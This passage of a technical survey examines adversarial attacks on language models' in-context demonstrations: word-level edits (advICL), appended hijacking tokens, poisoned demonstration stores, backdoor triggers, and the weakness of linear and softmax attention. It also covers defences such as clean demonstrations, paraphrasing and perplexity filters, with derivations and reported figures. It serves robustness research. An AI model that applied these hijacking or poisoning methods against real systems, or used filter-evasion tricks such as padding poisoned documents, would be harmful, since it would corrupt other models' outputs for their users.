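Demonstrations can also do harm when all of them are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews and updated the label whenever the edit changed the right answer. For instance, they changed a positive review to begin with "I can't say" and labelled it "negative". Each prompt contained an explicit instruction to judge sentiment and 32 demonstrations. The researchers replaced between a quarter and all of the demonstrations with edited ones.

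The models spanned several generations, from Llama 2 to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell consistently, sometimes below what the models achieved without demonstrations. Adding irrelevant facts or numbers to demonstrations of logic and arithmetic problems, without changing the answers, also lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell more for smaller models, on harder tasks, and when a larger share of the demonstrations was edited.

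Qiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of negated sentences primes the model to reverse sentiment, even for plain queries. As in context hijacking, checking the demonstrations for errors would not reveal the problem. But the researchers picked the edited demonstrations at random, without fitting them to a query, so the problem can arise without an attacker.

### Searching for harmful edits

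*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced advICL, an attack that makes small changes to the demonstration texts, such as misspellings or substituted words, without changing the labels. It limits how far each text may drift from its original meaning. It searches for these changes separately for each query, and needs the model's label probabilities but not its weights. Human annotators judged about 90% of the successful alterations they checked to be acceptable in coherence, grammar and fluency.

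The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 7B before and after the attack. The model classifies encyclopedia entries by topic in DBpedia, film reviews by sentiment in SST-2, and questions by type in TREC. In RTE, it judges whether one text follows from another.

| Task | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 71.0 → 28.8 | 78.4 → 6.8 | 77.8 → 1.8 |
| SST-2 | 69.0 → 40.0 | 81.8 → 45.8 | 92.2 → 40.2 |
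| TREC | 53.4 → 31.0 | 51.0 → 11.0 | 58.4 → 5.4 |
| RTE | 73.4 → 16.4 | 59.0 → 0.2 | 61.8 → 0.0 |

The researchers measured success as the share of correctly answered queries that the attack turned into errors. On DBpedia, this share rose from 59% with one demonstration to 98% with eight, and they concluded that in-context learning becomes less robust as demonstrations are added. But the attacker could edit every demonstration, so adding demonstrations also gave the attacker more text to edit. The experiment does not show that longer prompts are weaker when the number of altered demonstrations is fixed.

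On SST-2, the attack's success rate against LLaMA 7B rose from 42% with one demonstration to 56% with eight because the model's accuracy without the attack was higher with eight. Its accuracy under attack was about 40% in both cases.

In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) tried to make models give one chosen answer to every query. They appended out-of-place words to the text of each demonstration and left the labels unchanged. Finding the words required full access to the model, but they then used the same words for all the test queries. In a later revision they added Llama 3.1 8B, with "positive" as the target answer. With four demonstrations, the attack reduced the share of negative SST-2 reviews that this model recognised from 91.6% to 8.2%. With eight demonstrations, the share fell from 81.0% to zero, and the three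 other models in the main comparison recognised less than 1% under attack.

With only two demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B still recognised 73.4% of the negative reviews. Robustness again appears to fall as prompts get longer, but each extra demonstration also added an alteration. Accuracy did not always fall with more demonstrations. When LLaMA 7B sorted news into four topics and the target was "tech", it classified 20% of sports articles correctly with four altered demonstrations and 56% with eight.

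### Poisoned collections and hidden triggers

Many applications draw their demonstrations from a stored collection, and someone who tampers with the collection may not know the later queries or the model. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation with five classification tasks and prompts of five randomly chosen demonstrations. The researchers changed up to five words, characters or tokens per text and kept the labels, using a program to select the edits that most changed a model's internal vectors.

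Replacing words with synonyms throughout the collection reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy on film reviews from 88.6% to 18.5%. Random labels reduced it only to 82.1%. A model that always gave the same valid label would score about 50% on this task, so Llama 2 must often have reversed its answers or produced something other than a valid label. The second explanation is more likely, because accuracy on the two four-label tasks also fell to between 11 and 14%, well below what guessing would achieve. In that case, the edits mostly stopped the model from doing the task rather than teaching it a wrong rule.

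Poisoning just 10% of the collection still lowered accuracy on film reviews by more than 7%. Only about 41% of prompts with five demonstrations would then contain a poisoned text, usually one. If the other prompts were unaffected, accuracy on the affected ones fell by about 17%.

In a backdoor attack, poisoned demonstrations teach the model to give the attacker's answer when a trigger, such as an unusual word, appears in the query, and to behave normally otherwise. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model learns both the real task and the backdoor from the prompt, and that the attack's success depends on how strongly the model favors one over the other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version called BadChain, which hides the backdoor in worked reasoning examples. The survey also reports a finding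 that models with stronger reasoning were more vulnerable to backdoors.

### Retrieved demonstrations

Retrieval-based in-context learning selects the stored examples most similar to the query as demonstrations. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) compared this method with choosing demonstrations at random, using LLaMA 2 7B, six datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt. Without an attack, the best of three retrievers raised average accuracy from 79.9% to 83.2%. Retrieval also made the model more robust to altered queries.

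Against altered demonstrations, the results depended on the attack. The table shows the average percentage of the original accuracy that each attack removed.

| Attack | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Edited texts (advICL) | 24 | 28–31 |
| Swapped labels | 89 | 89–91 |
| Swapped labels, same number of each label | 60 | 53–56 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on retrieved demonstrations and so are more vulnerable when someone alters those demonstrations. The advICL results support this. However, when the attacker swapped labels but had to preserve their frequencies, retrieval looked slightly safer, mainly because it helped a lot on TREC. The lower damage in the last row fits Yoo and colleagues' finding on label frequency.

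The researchers also gave 100 RTE examples to people, who answered 88% correctly when the examples were unaltered, 81% after advICL, and 63% after unrestricted label swapping. Swapped labels misled people too, probably because they changed what the prompt seemed to ask for, so advICL's small text edits are better evidence of a weakness specific to the models.

### Transfer to other queries and models

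Edits that the advICL program had fitted to one query often failed on others. With eight demonstrations, they removed 33% of LLaMA 7B's accuracy on unseen DBpedia queries and slightly raised its accuracy on RTE. The researchers then fitted the edits to 15 queries at once. The loss on unseen queries rose to 72% on DBpedia, 50% on TREC and 41% on SST-2, but only 10% on RTE, where the direct attack had succeeded every time. Much of the direct attack's strength therefore came from fitting the edits to the query being tested. On RTE, the loss on unseen queries fell from 20% with one demonstration to 10% with eight, whereas the direct attack grew stronger with more demonstrations.

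Zhou and colleagues found that their additions kept working with new sets of demonstrations, and that additions learned on one film-review dataset worked on another. Both datasets use the same task, so the second result does not show transfer between tasks.

Attacks transferred unevenly between models. Texts that He and colleagues altered using Llama 2 7B cut the accuracy of other open models on film reviews by more than 30%. Synonym replacement lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.1% to 81.5% on the same task, and by about 11 points on average across the five tasks. In Yu and colleagues' RTE experiments, most attacks succeeded 15 to 40% of the time on other models of similar size, but the advICL edits did not transfer at all. He and colleagues designed their edits to disturb the model's internal vectors generally, which may explain why they transferred better than edits tuned to one query and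 one model's label probabilities.

### Defences in the prompt

Users of closed models cannot retrain them, so several studies tested defences that only change the prompt. Zhou and colleagues added a few clean demonstrations before or after the altered ones, and compared this with Onion, a filter that removes words that do not fit their context. The table shows the percentage of negative SST-2 reviews that each model classified as negative when the prompt contained four altered demonstrations.

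| Model | No attack | Attack | Clean ones before | Clean ones after | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 17.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 | 17.8 | 67.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 43.8 | 8.0 |

Clean demonstrations at the start of the prompt helped every model, but none regained its original accuracy, and Llama 3.1 8B, the newest, recovered less than half of what it had lost. Placing them next to the query did not help two of the models. The attackers in this test chose their additions for prompts without the extra demonstrations, and might have done better if they had planned for the defence. But with one-sided labels, Liu found that a correct demonstration helped next to the query and not at the start, so no single position is best against every kind of corruption.

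Ren and colleagues defend against backdoors with clean demonstrations, which they select by similarity and the model's confidence. They report that this also protects closed models such as GPT-4.

Another defence is to have a language model rewrite the demonstrations. He and colleagues used GPT-4 to paraphrase the poisoned film reviews before giving them to Llama 2 7B. This raised accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% when the poison was extra tokens at the end, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% when it was synonyms. Paraphrasing clean reviews lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. A paraphrase tends to drop irrelevant additions, but a misleading synonym can survive because it looks like part of the meaning.

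Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, have a similar weakness. In He and colleagues' film reviews, average perplexity was 5.5 for clean texts and 6.7 for texts with synonyms substituted, which leaves little room for a threshold to separate them. Attackers can also adapt to a filter. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested filters for poisoned reference documents and found that padding those documents to a normal length with shuffled words raised one filter's miss rate from zero to 83%.

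### Comparisons between finished models

These experiments show that pretrained transformers are vulnerable to altered demonstrations, but they provide little evidence of how much the architecture contributes, because almost all of them compare finished models that differ in training data, tuning and size at the same time.

The evidence on model size is hard to interpret. With two altered demonstrations, LLaMA 7B correctly classified 0.4% of negative SST-2 reviews and LLaMA 13B 37.8%, but with eight, neither classified any correctly. Zhou and colleagues also cite OPT 2.7B as easier to attack than OPT 6.7B. But OPT 2.7B correctly classified only 38.6% of the negative reviews with two clean demonstrations, so it was already strongly biased towards the attacker's target label.

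GPT-4 resisted attacks better than the open models in He and colleagues' tests, but the researchers attacked the open models directly and gave GPT-4 texts altered for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4's size, its training or its differences from Llama 2 could each explain the result. Yu and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeeded about 6 percentage points less often on LLaMA 2 70B than on the 13B version, but they had developed the attacks on a smaller model.

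Yu and colleagues came closer to comparing architectures by testing Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its several feed-forward networks. Mixtral was at least as vulnerable as the ordinary Mistral model from the same developer. The two models also differ in total size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the experts.

An attack's success can depend more on the limits placed on the attacker than on the choice of model. The original advICL attack succeeded on every RTE query that LLaMA 7B had answered correctly with eight demonstrations. Yu and colleagues' version could change at most 15% of the words and only one of the two texts in each demonstration. It reduced LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy on the same task by 14%.

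Robustness depended on how the answer was read out, even when the weights were identical. Yu and colleagues tested a procedure that combines LLaMA 2 7B's prediction with the labels of stored examples for which the model gives similar output probabilities. Under advICL, this procedure lost 77% of its accuracy, while ordinary prompting lost 24%. Part of the vulnerability in this test therefore came from the procedure around the transformer. None of the experiments changed the attention mechanism while keeping the training the same, so they do not show how much attention itself contributes.

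## How one example can set the output of linear attention

In a one-layer linear transformer, simple algebra gives each demonstration's exact contribution to the answer. Anwar and colleagues used this to prove that an attacker can make the trained model output any number by replacing a single demonstration.

### The prediction as an average

The task is regression, where every label is $y=w\cdot x$ for a hidden $w$. Each demonstration fills one column of the matrix $E$, and the prediction depends on the product $EE^{\top}/M$, where $M$ is the number of demonstrations in the prompt. This product contains sums of inputs multiplied by inputs, labels multiplied by inputs, and squared labels.

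*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that training from a suitable starting point leaves only the second kind in the prediction, because the weights that would bring in the other two stay at zero. The result is

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,(x_i\cdot A\,x_{\text{query}}).$$

The query's own column adds nothing, because it has a zero in place of a label. The matrix $A$ comes from the trained weights. For standard normal inputs and training prompts with $N$ demonstrations, it simply multiplies by

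$$\frac{1}{1+(d+1)/N},$$

which is about 0.66 for $d=20$ and $N=40$ and approaches 1 as training prompts get longer.

One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction. The step starts from a linear rule with weights $u=0$, which predicts zero for every input. The rule's average squared error on the demonstrations falls fastest if $u$ moves in the direction $\frac{1}{M}\sum y_i x_i$. Multiplying this direction by $A$ (preconditioning) gives the new weights, and applying them to the query gives the formula above.

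The formula also explains why random label noise does little harm. With $d=20$ and 40 demonstrations, noise of variance 1 in every label typically shifts the prediction by about 0.5, while the labels have a standard deviation of about 4.5. But the formula doesn't limit the size of any single term, so one large enough term can outweigh all the others.

### Solving for the false label

Suppose the attacker replaces the first demonstration with $(x',y')$ and wants the output $y_{\text{bad}}$. Let $R$ be the sum of the terms from the other demonstrations:

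$$R=\sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i\,(x_i\cdot A\,x_{\text{query}}).$$

The output is then $\frac{1}{M}\left(y'\,(x'\cdot A\,x_{\text{query}})+R\right)$. Setting this equal to $y_{\text{bad}}$ and solving for the label gives

$$y'=\frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}}-R}{x'\cdot A\,x_{\text{query}}}.$$

This fails only if the denominator is zero, which has probability zero when the inputs come from a normal distribution. The attacker can therefore use an ordinary input and change only the label. Alternatively, the attacker can pick any label other than zero and solve for the input:

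$$x'=\frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}}-R}{y'\,\lVert A\,x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2}\,A\,x_{\text{query}}.$$

Anwar and colleagues prove that both attacks work at every stage of training. The attacker needs to know $A$, the query and the other demonstrations.

In a one-dimensional example with four demonstrations of $x=1$ and $y=2$, a query of 1 and $A=1$, the prediction is the average of the four labels, which is 2. To force an output of −10 by altering one label, an attacker must make the four labels add up to −40. The other three add up to 6, so the altered label must be −46. With 40 demonstrations, the labels must add up to −400, so the altered label must be −478. In this example, the label has to change $M$ times as much as the output, where $M$ is the number of demonstrations.

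Setting $A=1$ is a simplification. A one-dimensional model trained on prompts with four demonstrations would have $A=2/3$, and the attacker would need a label of −66.

In 20 dimensions, an attacker can move the output with a less extreme change to the input than to the label. With 40 demonstrations and a typical input, moving the output by 10 requires a label of about 136, or 30 times the labels' standard deviation. The label must be this large because most inputs are nearly at right angles to the query, which makes $x'\cdot A\,x_{\text{query}}$ small compared with its largest possible value. If the attacker points the input in the query's direction, a label of ordinary size is enough, and the input only has to be about seven times its usual length.

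### Labels with a limited range

The label attack relies on values such as −478, which are not valid labels in a classification task. If every label is either +1 or −1, a wrong label can only reverse the sign of its own term. For example, with 40 demonstrations that all have $x=1$ and the label +1, the prediction is 1. Flipping one label lowers it to 0.95, and the sign changes only when more than half the labels are wrong. With inputs like these, linear attention behaves like the majority learner described earlier.

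Limiting the labels does not stop attacks on the inputs. If four demonstrations each have input 1 and label +1, an attacker can change one input to −4 and leave the labels alone. The prediction becomes $(-4+3)/4=-0.25$, which has the wrong sign. Full protection would also require limiting the inputs.

Language models take their tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot make a word's vector arbitrarily large. If a model also averaged terms of limited size with equal weights, one wrong demonstration among eight would have little effect on its output. Jiao and colleagues found that one wrong demonstration often had a large effect on pretrained models, so those models must weight demonstrations unequally or combine them in some other way.

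### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Zuo and Zuo (2022), in *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression*, give the mean and the median as the standard examples. One bad value among $n$ can move the mean that far, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$, while the median's is about one half. In the one-dimensional example, the labels 2, 2, 2 and −46 have a mean of −10 but a median of 2.

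The trained linear transformer has a breakdown point of $1/M$, the lowest possible. Ordinary least squares shares this breakdown point because its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs and the query. Changing any label with a nonzero weight can produce any output. Anwar and colleagues therefore attribute the weakness to the algorithm the transformer has learned, which cannot find and remove outliers.

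Least squares is harder to attack through the inputs alone. With the four demonstrations above, it predicts

$$\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}.$$

In least squares, a very large input increases the denominator as well as the numerator, which cancels much of its effect. If the attacker changes one input and leaves its label at 2, the prediction cannot fall below about −0.15. Linear attention has no denominator, so changing the same input to −23 moves the prediction to −10. One gradient step is therefore vulnerable to changed labels, as least squares is, and also to very large inputs.

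Changing the weights of a one-layer linear transformer would not fix this problem. Whatever the weights, the output is a polynomial of degree at most two in each label, so if it depends on a label at all, a large enough value of that label can push it beyond any limit. Unlimited sensitivity to a single label is therefore architectural, in the sense defined earlier, for this small architecture. The argument does not apply to models with softmax attention.

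Some regression methods do much better than least squares. Least trimmed squares looks for the rule that fits best after discarding the demonstrations with the largest errors. Its breakdown point with $n$ demonstrations and $p$ unknowns is

$$\frac{\lfloor (n-p)/2\rfloor+1}{n},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Zuo and Zuo note that this is the highest value for any method whose estimate shifts by a fixed rule when someone adds that rule to all the labels. For 40 demonstrations and 20 unknowns it is 11/40, or 27.5%. This matches the earlier counting argument, which showed that the hidden rule is recoverable with up to ten corrupted demonstrations.

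Replacing squared errors with absolute errors is not enough to protect the fit from one bad demonstration. According to Zuo and Zuo, least absolute deviations, which generalises the median to regression, has a breakdown point of only $1/n$. It is this low because the definition of breakdown point lets the attacker replace the input as well as the label, and a demonstration with an extreme input can pull the fitted rule towards itself.

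### Attacks on GPT-2-style transformers

No comparable formula exists for a full transformer, so Anwar and colleagues searched for attacks numerically. They trained 8-layer GPT-2-style models, with about 6.4 million parameters, on the same task with 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations. They chose some demonstrations at random, set the values under attack to zero and adjusted them over 100 steps of gradient descent to move the model's answer towards the one that an unrelated rule, at right angles to the true one, would give. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts and three models trained from different random starting weights.

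Altering one demonstration's input was enough to bring the output very close to the target, but altering labels usually required several demonstrations. Altering both the input and the label of a demonstration worked slightly better than altering the input alone. Extra layers brought no consistent improvement.

The difficulty of the label attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed labels that would have worked. In the linear model, changing one label always suffices. Anwar and colleagues also ran a 1,000-step search against ordinary least squares, where a single label is also certain to suffice, and changing one label still worked much less well than changing one input. A rough calculation explains this result. In this setting a typical label has a weight of about 0.16 in the least-squares prediction, and at the study's step size the search would close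 less than half of the gap to the target.

GPT-2 also rescales the vector at each position to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward part. This limits how much an extreme label can contribute, which could make the model more resistant to such labels. Another possible explanation is that a label gives the attacker only one number to adjust, compared with 20 for an input. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

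### Transfer between models and what it reveals

Anwar and colleagues then used attacks to compare what different models had learned. If two models compute the same function, an attack that forces a chosen output from one should force the same output from the other.

Anwar and colleagues first calculated attacks from the gradient-step formula. These attacks hit the target almost exactly on one-layer linear transformers trained in the ordinary way, so their success does not depend on the theorem's idealised training procedure. On GPT-2-style models of several depths, the same attacks caused large errors but missed the target. The researchers take this as evidence that the larger models do not carry out one step of gradient descent.

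Accuracy on clean prompts supports the same conclusion. The error formula in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* implies a squared error of about 0.34 per dimension for the one-layer model with 40 demonstrations. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer reached 0.0006, which a single gradient step of this kind could not achieve.

On clean prompts, the larger models are about as accurate as least squares, so it is harder to tell whether they carry it out. Under input attacks, their predictions diverged from those of least squares, and the gap grew as the target moved further from the true answer. The gap was also larger when the researchers designed the attack against a transformer rather than against least squares. Transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that least squares does not. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* likewise rejects the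 idea that transformers solve this task by least squares.

Surprisingly, attacks transferred less well between larger models even when the models differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks that altered three inputs transferred well between models with 3 layers and between models with 6, but progressively worse between larger ones. Attacks on seven labels followed the same pattern. When the source and target had different depths, attacks still transferred between small and medium models, but attacks on large models rarely worked on other models.

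Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers may learn different algorithms from different starting weights. Their results show that models with similar accuracy on ordinary prompts can respond very differently to altered ones, but not that the models use different methods on ordinary prompts. Two models could follow the same general procedure with slightly different internal values, and an attack tuned closely to one could then miss its target on the other. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities.

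The evidence on size also comes from only a few models. For each pair of different depths, the researchers randomly chose one source model and one target model. In the comparisons with least squares, the 16-layer transformer always behaved anomalously, and the 12-layer and 2-layer ones sometimes did. Some of the poor transfer could therefore be due to peculiarities of particular training runs.

Poor transfer makes attacks harder in practice, because an attacker who wants to force a chosen answer from a large model may need access to that model. It matters less to an attacker who only wants to cause errors, since the attacks from the gradient-step formula did cause them.

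### The number and the share of altered demonstrations

Anwar and colleagues trained separate 8-layer models on prompts of different lengths and attacked each model with prompts of the length it was trained on. Longer prompts made the models harder to hijack when the attacker could alter a fixed number of demonstrations, but length made almost no difference when the attacker could alter a fixed share of them.

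Linear attention behaves the same way because every term in the average has weight $1/M$. The table uses the earlier one-dimensional example, where every label is 2 and the attacker wants an output of −10.

| Demonstrations | Altered | Share altered | Label needed in each altered demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | −46 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | −478 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.25% | −4,798 |
| 40 | 10 | 25% | −46 |
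| 400 | 100 | 25% | −46 |

This distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict over whether adding demonstrations makes a model safer. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* claims that adding them lowers robustness, but in its experiments the number of alterations grew with the prompt. Zhou and colleagues added clean demonstrations as a defence. This reduced the altered share of the prompt and often restored some accuracy.

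*From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports a similar benefit from correct demonstrations. A wrong demonstration disturbed the model's internal representation of the task, but the disturbance faded as more correct ones followed. Accuracy changed little until more than 40% of the demonstrations were wrong.

When a model has prior knowledge, the outcome depends on the length of the prompt as well as the share of wrong labels. In the Bayesian calculation used earlier, the odds depend on the difference between the numbers of correct and wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, eight demonstrations leave a surplus of four correct labels and 32 leave a surplus of 16, so the longer prompt favours the right rule more strongly. If three-quarters are wrong, the longer prompt favours the wrong rule more strongly and is more likely to override the model's prior knowledge. Anwar and colleagues'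 regression models could not show this effect, because their training favoured no particular direction of the hidden vector.

They also trained each model on prompts of the length used in its test, whereas most users who add demonstrations are lengthening the prompt of a fixed model. Jiao and colleagues' results for fixed models show that a small corrupted share does not guarantee safety.

A longer prompt would help a good robust estimator more than it helps linear attention. In 20 dimensions, least trimmed squares can withstand 10 corrupted demonstrations out of 40, 30 out of 80 and 190 out of 400, so the share it tolerates rises from 25% to almost half. Linear attention cannot withstand even one corrupted demonstration at any of these lengths if the attacker can make its label as large as needed.

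## Softmax attention and gated models when many examples are corrupted

A single altered example can control the output of linear attention. Most language models use softmax attention instead, and some newer models supplement or replace attention with a gated memory. In some tests, softmax attention and gated models both tolerate far more corruption than linear attention, but the corrupted examples in those tests were easy to recognise.

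### What softmax limits

A softmax head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, so if every value is a label of +1 or −1, an attacker cannot push the output outside the range from −1 to +1. Within that range, the limit of one on each weight adds little protection, because one demonstration can still take almost all the weight.

Suppose a prompt has $M$ demonstrations, and the corrupted one has a score that is higher than all the others by $g$. If the others have equal scores, the corrupted demonstration has the weight

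$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+M-1}.$$

The table shows the result for 40 demonstrations, of which 39 have the label +1 and the corrupted one has −1.

| Score advantage $g$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the corrupted demonstration | 0.025 | 0.159 | 0.583 | 0.912 | 0.987 |
| Output of the head | 0.95 | 0.68 | −0.17 | −0.82 | −0.97 |

With 40 demonstrations, one of them corrupted, softmax attention's answer changes sign once the corrupted demonstration's score is more than 3.7 above the score of the clean ones. With 400 demonstrations the threshold is 6.0, so a prompt ten times as long gives little extra protection. In linear attention, if the clean demonstrations all have a score of 1, the corrupted one needs a score above 39 in the shorter prompt and above 399 in the longer one. A demonstration that matches the query unusually well can therefore mislead softmax attention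 more easily than linear attention.

Softmax does not help against labels of unlimited size either. When all the scores are equal, the head computes an ordinary mean, so the extreme labels that work against linear attention also work here. Including the label in the score cannot reduce the weight of extreme labels of both signs, because the score is linear in the label. If large positive labels lose weight, large negative ones gain it, and the attacker can choose the sign. A single softmax head that averages raw labels therefore has the same breakdown point as linear attention, $1/M$.

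### Normalisation and the size of values

Full transformers avoid this problem through normalisation, the rescaling of vectors already mentioned for GPT-2. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, describe the two common methods. The simpler one, RMSNorm, divides a vector $x$ with $d$ entries by its length $|x|$ and then rescales it:

$$\text{norm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{|x|}\sqrt{d}.$$

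Here $\gamma$ holds one learned scale for each entry, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If all the scales are 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm, the other method, also subtracts the mean of the entries. With either method, the learned parameters cap the size of the vectors that enter attention, whatever the prompt contains.

Even after normalisation, an enormous label can dominate the vector's direction and crowd out information about the input. Normalisation also does little to keep the weights balanced. Measurements by Castin and colleagues on pretrained GPT-2 and BERT (an older transformer for text) suggest that vectors of the usual size could have scores in the hundreds. An advantage of 3.7 was enough in the example above, so one token could in principle outweigh all the others in any realistic prompt.

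### How sharply the output can change

A function has a Lipschitz constant of $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no such constant when its inputs can be of any size.

Their argument is easiest to follow when every token is a single number. Position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight $P_{ij}$, based on the score $a\,x_ix_j$, and outputs the average $f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$. If $x_i=0$, all $N$ weights are equal, and the output changes with $x_i$ at the rate

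$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\text{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac{1}{N}.$$

The rate is 67 for the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with $a=1$, and about 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. A tiny change to the first token shifts the weights towards one of two distant values.

In a prompt, the position that reads the demonstrations is usually the query's, so this extreme case concerns a perturbed query. For a change to another position, the same calculation gives

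$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}=P_{ij}\left[1+a\,x_i(x_j-f_i)\right].$$

The effect of a small edit to a demonstration is thus proportional to the demonstration's existing weight. A larger edit can also change that weight.

Limiting the size of the inputs, as normalisation does, restores a finite Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues prove that this constant grows at most like $\sqrt{n}$ with the number of tokens $n$, with or without a causal mask, and that some inputs reach this rate. On extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, they measured slower growth, close to $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, doubling the length raises sensitivity by about 19%, compared with 41% in the worst case. But pretrained GPT-2 sometimes exceeded the $\sqrt{n}$ rate, apparently because the size of its normalised vectors varied with the length of the text.

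The worst case is a poor guide to real prompts for two reasons. The researchers built their worst inputs directly as vectors, with one token at one point and all the others at another, and these vectors may not correspond to any text. The constant also measures the combined movement of all positions. If 100 positions attend only to one token and that token moves by 1, every output moves by 1 and the combined distance is $\sqrt{100}=10$, but the final position, which gives the answer, moves by only 1.

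Later bounds take account of how a head distributes its attention. The softmax step is not the source of the unlimited sensitivity, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the weights never change by more than half as much as the scores. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, sharpen this with the two largest weights, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The softmax step multiplies a small change in the scores by at most

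$$p_1(1-p_1+p_2).$$

This factor is 0.5 when two tokens share all the attention equally, which is when a head is most sensitive. It is 0.025 when 40 tokens share the attention equally, and about 0.02 when one token has 99% and another has 1%.

A head can have very low sensitivity and still produce a wrong output, as it does when it gives 99% of its attention to a corrupted demonstration. Yudin and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a penalty on this factor. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 32.6% under a moderately strong attack on the image, but only from 2.1% to 3.6% under the strongest attack, and it fell by two points on clean images. They did not test language models.

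Kim and colleagues propose an alternative, L2 attention, which computes scores from the distance between query and key vectors. Its Lipschitz constant is finite even for unbounded inputs if the query and key matrices are the same. But a corrupted demonstration much closer to the query than the others can still receive nearly all the attention weight.

### Attention sinks as a damper

Many heads in trained language models give most of their attention to an "attention sink", a token with little meaning that is usually the first one in the prompt. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token in a typical prompt. They argue that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens and so limit how far a change to one token spreads.

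Their theoretical bound multiplies the attention weights along each path from the changed token to the output. With one head per layer and an attention sink that takes 80% of the attention, a path that moves between other tokens in two layers has a weight of at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The researchers also changed single words in texts, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how Gemma 7B's internal vectors changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the special token that normally starts the text.

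Gemma had learned to use that token, so removing it could have disrupted the model in other ways. The experiment also replaced words with near-synonyms and did not test wrong labels, where a sink may help less. In the example with 40 demonstrations, a score advantage of 4 gave an output of −0.17. If a sink with a value of zero took 80% of the attention, the output would shrink to −0.03 but still have the wrong sign. The sink weakens clean and corrupted demonstrations equally, so it cannot change which group determines the sign of the head's output.

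Sinks develop during training, and models form them in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components, but other models have sinks despite lacking one or more of these components. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), newer designs can avoid sinks by adding a gate to a head's output. The gate lets the head contribute nothing, so it no longer needs a sink to absorb unused attention. Kimi K3, a recent language model, has such gates in 24 attention layers and uses a form of linear attention with a fixed-size memory in the other 69.

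### Mamba and its gate

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of network that processes a prompt in order and stores information from it in a fixed-size memory. At each token, a gate determines how much new information enters the memory and how much old information remains.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, show that a simplified one-layer Mamba is linear attention with an extra factor $G_i$ for each demonstration:

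$$F=\sum_{i=1}^{M} G_i\,y_i\,(p_i\cdot W p_{\text{query}}),\qquad G_i=g_i\prod_{j>i}(1-g_j).$$

The vector $p_i$ contains the input and label of demonstration $i$, and $W$ comes from the trained weights. The gate $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $p_i$. The product runs over everything after demonstration $i$, including the query. Setting every $G_i$ to 1 gives linear attention.

Suppose three demonstrations each have a gate of 0.5. Their weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, apart from a factor that the query applies to all three, so recent demonstrations count for more. If the last one is corrupted and its gate falls to 0.01, the weights become about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.01, so the corrupted demonstration contributes little and erases little of the earlier ones.

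Linear attention cannot suppress a corrupted demonstration in this way, because a sign of corruption in the input can only add to or subtract from the demonstration's score. An adjustment that brings the score to zero when the demonstration matches the query gives the wrong score when it does not match. A gate multiplies the score, so it can suppress the demonstration in both cases.

### Corrupted examples with a familiar mark

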